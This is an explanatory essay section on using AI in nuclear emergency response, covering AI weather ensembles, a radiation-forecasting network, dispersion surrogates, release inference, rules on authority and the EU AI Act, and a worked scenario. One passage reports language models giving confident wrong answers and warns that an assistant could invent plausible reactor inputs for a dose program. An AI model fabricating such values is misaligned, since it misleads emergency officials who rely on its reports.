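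### AI weather forecasts

The European weather centre ECMWF (2025) put an AI ensemble into daily use on 1 July 2025, alongside its physics-based system. The centre runs the ensemble's 51 forecasts four times a day, up to 15 days ahead. According to ECMWF's newsletter, the ensemble beats the best physics-based models on many measures, by as much as 20%.

ECMWF trained the AI on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022, and then on its own estimates of conditions between 2018 and 2024. Each forecast still starts from the physics-based system's estimate of the current weather. While preparing a new version of that system, ECMWF found that the AI did worse when it started from the new version's data, although both versions described the same atmosphere. It had to retrain the AI, then replace both systems on the same day, 12 May 2026.

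An emergency centre could use the 51 forecasts to see how much the wind might vary over the coming days, but the forecasts are too coarse to show which town lies under a plume. The AI's grid points are about 31 kilometres apart, so the whole area of an hourly SPEEDI map from 2011 would fit between neighbouring points. Its forecasts are also six hours apart, and on 15 March 2011 the plume turned 45 degrees in three or four hours. Forecasters would need a finer local model to follow a plume across a 30-kilometre zone.

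### A radiation forecast without a source term

Researchers have also trained AI to forecast radiation directly. *Atmospheric Diffusion-Guided Spatio-Temporal Transformer for Nuclear Radiation Forecasting* (Lyu, Han and Liu, 2026) presents NRFormer+, a neural network that predicts readings at Japan's radiation monitoring posts. Its inputs are recent readings from 3,627 posts, the wind, temperature and humidity at 228 weather stations, the posts' locations and the time of year. It does not need plant data or a source term.

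For each post, the network uses the weather to estimate how easily radioactive material would spread. It compares the post's reading with its neighbours' to estimate how much would flow between them, and combines this with patterns learned from past readings. It then predicts every post's readings up to 24 steps ahead, in steps of four hours or one day.

The researchers trained the network on 60% of the readings from March 2021 to May 2025 and tested it on 20%. Its forecasts two days ahead had an average error of 2.0 nanosieverts (nSv) per hour, or about 2.5%. (A nanosievert is a thousandth of a microsievert.) Without the part that represents spreading, the error rose to 2.2 nSv per hour. The daily version took 13 seconds on one graphics processor to process all the data reserved for checking it during development.

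These are good results for ordinary days. The data begin ten years after the Fukushima accident, so neither the training nor the test included a large release. The highest dose rate in the data was about 7.2 µSv per hour, far below the readings that matter in an emergency:

| Dose rate | µSv per hour | Multiple of the highest value in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's trigger for relocation within a week | 20 | 3 |
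| Kawafusa, 15 March 2011 | 330 | 46 |
| Japan's trigger for evacuation within hours | 500 | 70 |
| Kamihatori, 12 March 2011 | 1,590 | 222 |

The network has therefore never been trained on a reading high enough to require anyone in Japan to move. At a kindergarten in Fukushima Prefecture, it did track two sudden, weather-driven jumps in readings better than the strongest rival model. But rain can cause such jumps by washing natural radioactivity out of the air, so tracking them is weak evidence that the network could forecast radiation from a damaged reactor.

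Lyu and colleagues' method of cleaning the data would also cause trouble in an accident. They removed spikes that looked physically implausible beside nearby readings, and filled long gaps with values typical of the season. Both steps make sense for training. If an emergency centre applied them to live data, the first could delete the earliest sign of a narrow plume, and the second could make a monitoring post disabled by the accident appear to show normal background radiation.

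The spreading calculation treats all directions alike, and wind direction enters the network as an ordinary input. The researchers list wind-aware transport and calibrated probabilities as future work. Wind-aware transport matters because direction was the most useful information available from SPEEDI in 2011.

### Faster runs and inferred releases

A learned substitute for a dispersion model is often called a surrogate. Researchers run a slow simulation many times in advance, then train a network to reproduce its results. *Interpolation-Driven Machine Learning Approaches for Plume Shine Dose Estimation* (2026) applies this method to plume shine, the radiation that people on the ground receive from a passing cloud. The inputs are the radioactive substance, the stability of the air, the release height and the distance downwind. They do not include the amount released, so somebody still has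 to supply it.

Other researchers are modeling what happens inside the reactor during an accident. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (Jeong, Khanal and colleagues, 2026) had support from Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, which runs South Korea's nuclear plants.

Surrogates could remove one obstacle to ensemble forecasts, the hours they take to compute, but more runs do not improve the assumptions behind them. In the earlier example of 90 runs, the town's estimated chance of a dangerous dose depended heavily on how likely specialists thought the largest release was, and it would depend on that just as much with 9,000 runs.

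AI may help more by estimating the release from measurements. *Deep Learning Surrogates for Real-Time Gas Emission Inversion* (2025) describes software that keeps many guesses about a gas leak's location and size. It calculates what the sensors should read under each guess and favours the guesses that best match the actual readings. A detailed airflow simulation is too slow to repeat for every guess, so a faster deep learning model, called a surrogate, does the calculation.

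*Rapid Parameter Inference with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) trains neural networks to work backwards from radiation detector readings and wind speeds to a radioactive release in a city. The networks learned from many simulated releases of caesium-137 and the readings that an array of detectors would record for each. The simulations used a simple plume model and varied the amount, place and wind speed. The networks also estimate their own uncertainty. That estimate can cover only the kinds of error the simulations contain, whereas a real release may involve rain, shifting winds or a different mix of substances.

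Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission took six days to produce its first such estimate in March 2011. Software could do the arithmetic in minutes, but it could not have supplied the measurements the commission lacked.

A small error in the forecast wind direction can badly distort the estimate of how much the plant released. Suppose an air sampler stands 10 kilometres from the plant in the earlier plume example. The forecast puts the centre of the plume directly over the sampler, but the real plume passes one kilometre to the side, about 6 degrees off. The sampler records roughly a fifth of the concentration at the centre, so the software estimates a release five times too small. If the plume passes two kilometres to the side, the estimate is more than 700 times too small. Working samplers elsewhere would reveal the error.

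Forecasting software displays an inferred release in the same units as a measured one. It also adjusts the inferred release until the resulting dose map matches readings from the monitoring posts. An official could easily mistake that match for independent confirmation, as NRC managers did in 1979 when the helicopter reading happened to match Barrett's calculation. Officials can check the map against a reading that the software has not yet used.

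### Language models that guess

A language-model assistant could summarise incoming reports, look up procedures or fill in the inputs for a dose program. *A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees* (2025) describes a more ambitious design, in which AI agents work through event trees (diagrams of what follows if each safety system works or fails) and recommend actions. The operators on its test platform are also language models, so the tests provide little evidence of how people in a control room would use the advice.

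Language models often answer factual questions incorrectly instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, which also include partial answers and refusals. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

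If a model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, a 59% rate would mean about 24 wrong answers among the other 40, and a 4% rate about two. An agency that chose a model for its accuracy alone could easily pick one that often guesses. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

The test requires models to recall facts, while an emergency assistant could consult plans and logs, so these percentages do not apply directly to it. But often no document records what matters most in the first hours, which is how much radioactive material is escaping. RASCAL, the NRC's dose program, requires the extent of fuel damage and the state of the containment as inputs. An assistant told to complete the form could invent plausible values for both. The NRC's staff also entered assumed values in 2011, but they knew the values were assumed. A form that accepts a value only with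 its source and time, and otherwise prints "unknown", would prevent some of these errors.

### Four ways to assign authority

An AI that produces a forecast in seconds saves little time if officials then wait hours for permission to act. Governments could assign that permission in at least four ways:

| Arrangement | Speed | Accountability | Local knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to a central decision-maker | Slow, since advice travels up and orders travel down | One named person | Little, unless someone asks the towns |
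| Release to local authorities and the public at the same time | Minutes to inform people, longer for each town to decide | Many officials | The most |
| Pre-agreed triggers | Minutes | Whoever set the trigger | Whatever planners included beforehand |
| Automatic action | Seconds | Whoever approved the system | The same, with no chance to add more on the day |

A central decision-maker is most valuable when places compete for the same help. If two towns need the same ambulances, neither mayor can fairly decide who gets them. A French prefect can also question a national body of specialists about the forecast. The arrangement fails when advice does not reach the decision-maker. SPEEDI's first map got no further than the crisis centre below the prime minister's office, where staff thought ministers did not need it. Faster software would only have delivered the map to those staff a little earlier.

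Simultaneous release of forecasts helps towns most when the right choice depends on something only they know. On the afternoon of 15 March 2011, officials in Minamisoma could have combined SPEEDI's forecast of the plume's direction with what they knew about the road to Sendai. But a small town may have nobody who can interpret a forecast, and neighbouring towns may draw different conclusions from the same map. More people may also leave than need to, as happened at Three Mile Island. Japan's present rule, which lets local governments consult forecasts at their own risk, has these same disadvantages and doesn't guarantee that local governments will receive a forecast.

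Pre-agreed triggers let officials debate the threshold before an emergency instead of during it. Triggers work best when they depend on a condition staff can observe directly, such as a loss of cooling. A trigger based on a calculated dose is riskier, because a technician who enters a very high release estimate as a precaution may set off an evacuation without realising it. Planners also have to decide what happens when the data stop, since missing readings can't cross a threshold. They could make the loss of plant data, together with a known loss of cooling, a trigger for sheltering indoors.

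Automatic action suits warnings that lose their value within seconds. Japan's earthquake early warning system detects the first tremors and sounds alarms on phones before the strongest shaking arrives. On 5 January 2018, it warned the Tokyo region of strong shaking that never came, because the software had treated two small, distant earthquakes as one large one. People lost a few minutes to that false alarm, but an automatic order to evacuate a hospital could kill patients, and the software might not have data on whether other facilities had beds for them.

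Even a brief false alarm needs a quick correction, so a system that issues warnings automatically would also need a way to withdraw them automatically. On 12 January 2020, an official in Ontario mistakenly sent phones across the province an alert about an incident at the Pickering nuclear plant, and the province took 108 minutes to send a second alert cancelling the first.

Control over an action should depend mainly on how much harm it would do if the forecast were wrong. Going indoors for two hours does little harm, so authorities can reasonably leave that instruction to a trigger or an automatic alert. Moving frail patients should require approval from a named person who has spoken to the hospital and has time to disagree. In the pathology experiment described earlier, experts made larger errors when they followed wrong AI advice under a ten-second deadline, so a rushed approval adds little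 protection.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system. Those people must also remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. The article does not mention the opposite error of rejecting useful advice, which was more common among Japanese agencies in March 2011.

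The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include nuclear emergency forecasting, but it does include two related uses. These are safety components in the management and operation of certain critical infrastructure, including electricity supply, and systems that dispatch emergency services or set their priorities. The high-risk rules therefore probably do not cover a national radiation office that uses AI only to draw a dose map for advisers. They could cover the same software if it also ranked nursing homes in order of priority for ambulances. AI that detects a release from inside a power plant might count as a safety component. These are interpretations of the text, and whether the rules apply would depend on the system's stated purpose.

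The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Organisations that use AI must already take steps to help their staff understand it, whether or not the system is high-risk. That duty could cover training emergency staff to tell an inferred release from a measured one. The Act leaves it to national law to decide who may order an evacuation.

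Nuclear regulators have written mainly about AI inside plants. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States advise developers to consider how serious a failure would be and how much the system does without human approval. The same considerations apply outside the plant, so a program that recommends sheltering needs less scrutiny than one that sends buses to a hospital without waiting for approval.

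The IAEA's work on AI has also concentrated on plants. It set up an AI working group for operating reactors and scheduled its *Technical Meeting on Artificial Intelligence Use in Nuclear Operations* for 30 November to 4 December 2026. Emergency planners have also discussed AI in emergency management, at conference roundtables reported in Nuclear Engineering International's *Nuclear emergency summit opens in Riyadh*. The IAEA's existing advice not to base urgent decisions on dose projections makes no exception for AI, and the reason for it still applies when software estimates the release.

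### A worked scenario

Suppose a reactor loses cooling at 13:10 and the operators declare a general emergency at 13:25. Under the plan, people within 5 kilometres leave and those between 5 and 30 kilometres go indoors. At 14:05 the plant's data feed fails. Eleven of the 20 monitoring posts still work, and soon after 15:00 dose rates rise at four of them. An AI system at the national forecasting centre infers a release and sends this message:

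> This 15:20 estimate is based on monitoring posts and is not a measurement of the release. The plant has sent no data since 14:05. Readings at 4 of 11 working posts suggest that a release began at about 15:00, but there is a 10% chance that this is a false alarm caused by rain or faulty instruments. Our estimate that the wind is blowing towards the north-west is fairly reliable. The plume should reach the town 10 km away at about 15:55, but could arrive between 15:35 and 16:45. We estimate that 3 × 10¹⁴ Bq of iodine-131 has been released so far, but this is very uncertain, and the likely range is 6 × 10¹³ to 1.5 × 10¹⁵ Bq. The estimated thyroid dose to an adult outdoors in the town is about 56 mSv, with a likely range of 11 to 280 mSv. The overall chance of exceeding the 50 mSv criterion for iodine tablets is about 50%. We do not know whether the release will continue. All existing orders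 remain in force. We recommend immediately asking the plant by satellite telephone whether operators have vented, and taking an air sample at the river bridge. The next update is at 15:40.

The doses come from the earlier plume example. If there is a release, it has a 90% chance of falling between one-fifth and five times the estimate. If the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve, the chance of the dose exceeding 50 mSv is then about 55%. Allowing for the 10% chance of a false alarm reduces this to 49%.

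The message goes to the national headquarters, the regional governor, every town within 50 kilometres, hospitals, care homes and the monitoring teams at the same moment, by two separate routes. Staff telephone anyone who has not confirmed receipt within five minutes. The public sees the same text online, beneath a plain instruction to stay indoors. Officials have agreed beforehand who may do what:

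| Action | Who may order it | Is the AI estimate enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Send monitoring teams north-west | Head of monitoring | Yes |
| Tell people under the plume beyond 30 km to go indoors | The mayor, or an automatic alert that expires after three hours | Yes |
| Hold buses or close a road | The mayor or police commander | Yes, after checking where the buses are |
| Tell people to take iodine tablets | Regional health chief | Yes, if the chance of exceeding 50 mSv is above 10% |
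| Evacuate people beyond 5 km | Head of the national headquarters | No, this needs a measured trigger or confirmation from the plant |
| Move hospital patients | Hospital director and regional health chief | No, this also needs beds, vehicles and nurses |
| Cancel or narrow an existing order | Head of the national headquarters | No |

The health chief tells people in the town to take their tablets. With 35 minutes left, this works only if households already have the tablets. The mayor knows that buses from the evacuated zone are due to pass under the plume, so sends them south.

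At 15:35, plant staff answer the satellite telephone and explain that operators vented the reactor through a filter just before 15:00. The filter should have removed most of the iodine. The posts had detected mainly noble gases, which raise the dose rate as they pass but do not collect in the thyroid. The AI had forecast the direction correctly, but its iodine estimate was far too high because it had assumed a mixture typical of an unfiltered release. The air sample at the bridge later confirms this.

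The next message corrects the estimate, identifies the wrong assumption and goes to everyone who received the first. Some people have taken a tablet they did not need and a few buses have made a detour, but the hospital's patients have not been moved.

For investigators to reconstruct all of this, the log needs the original readings, a list of monitoring posts that sent no data, the weather forecast, the software version and the assumed mix of radionuclides. It should also show when each person received and opened each message, what they ordered or declined to order, and why. A copy should be kept outside the region so that it survives the accident and isn't lost when a mailbox fills up. The AI Act generally requires automatic logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but Fukushima Prefecture published its findings on the lost SPEEDI emails 13 months after the accident.
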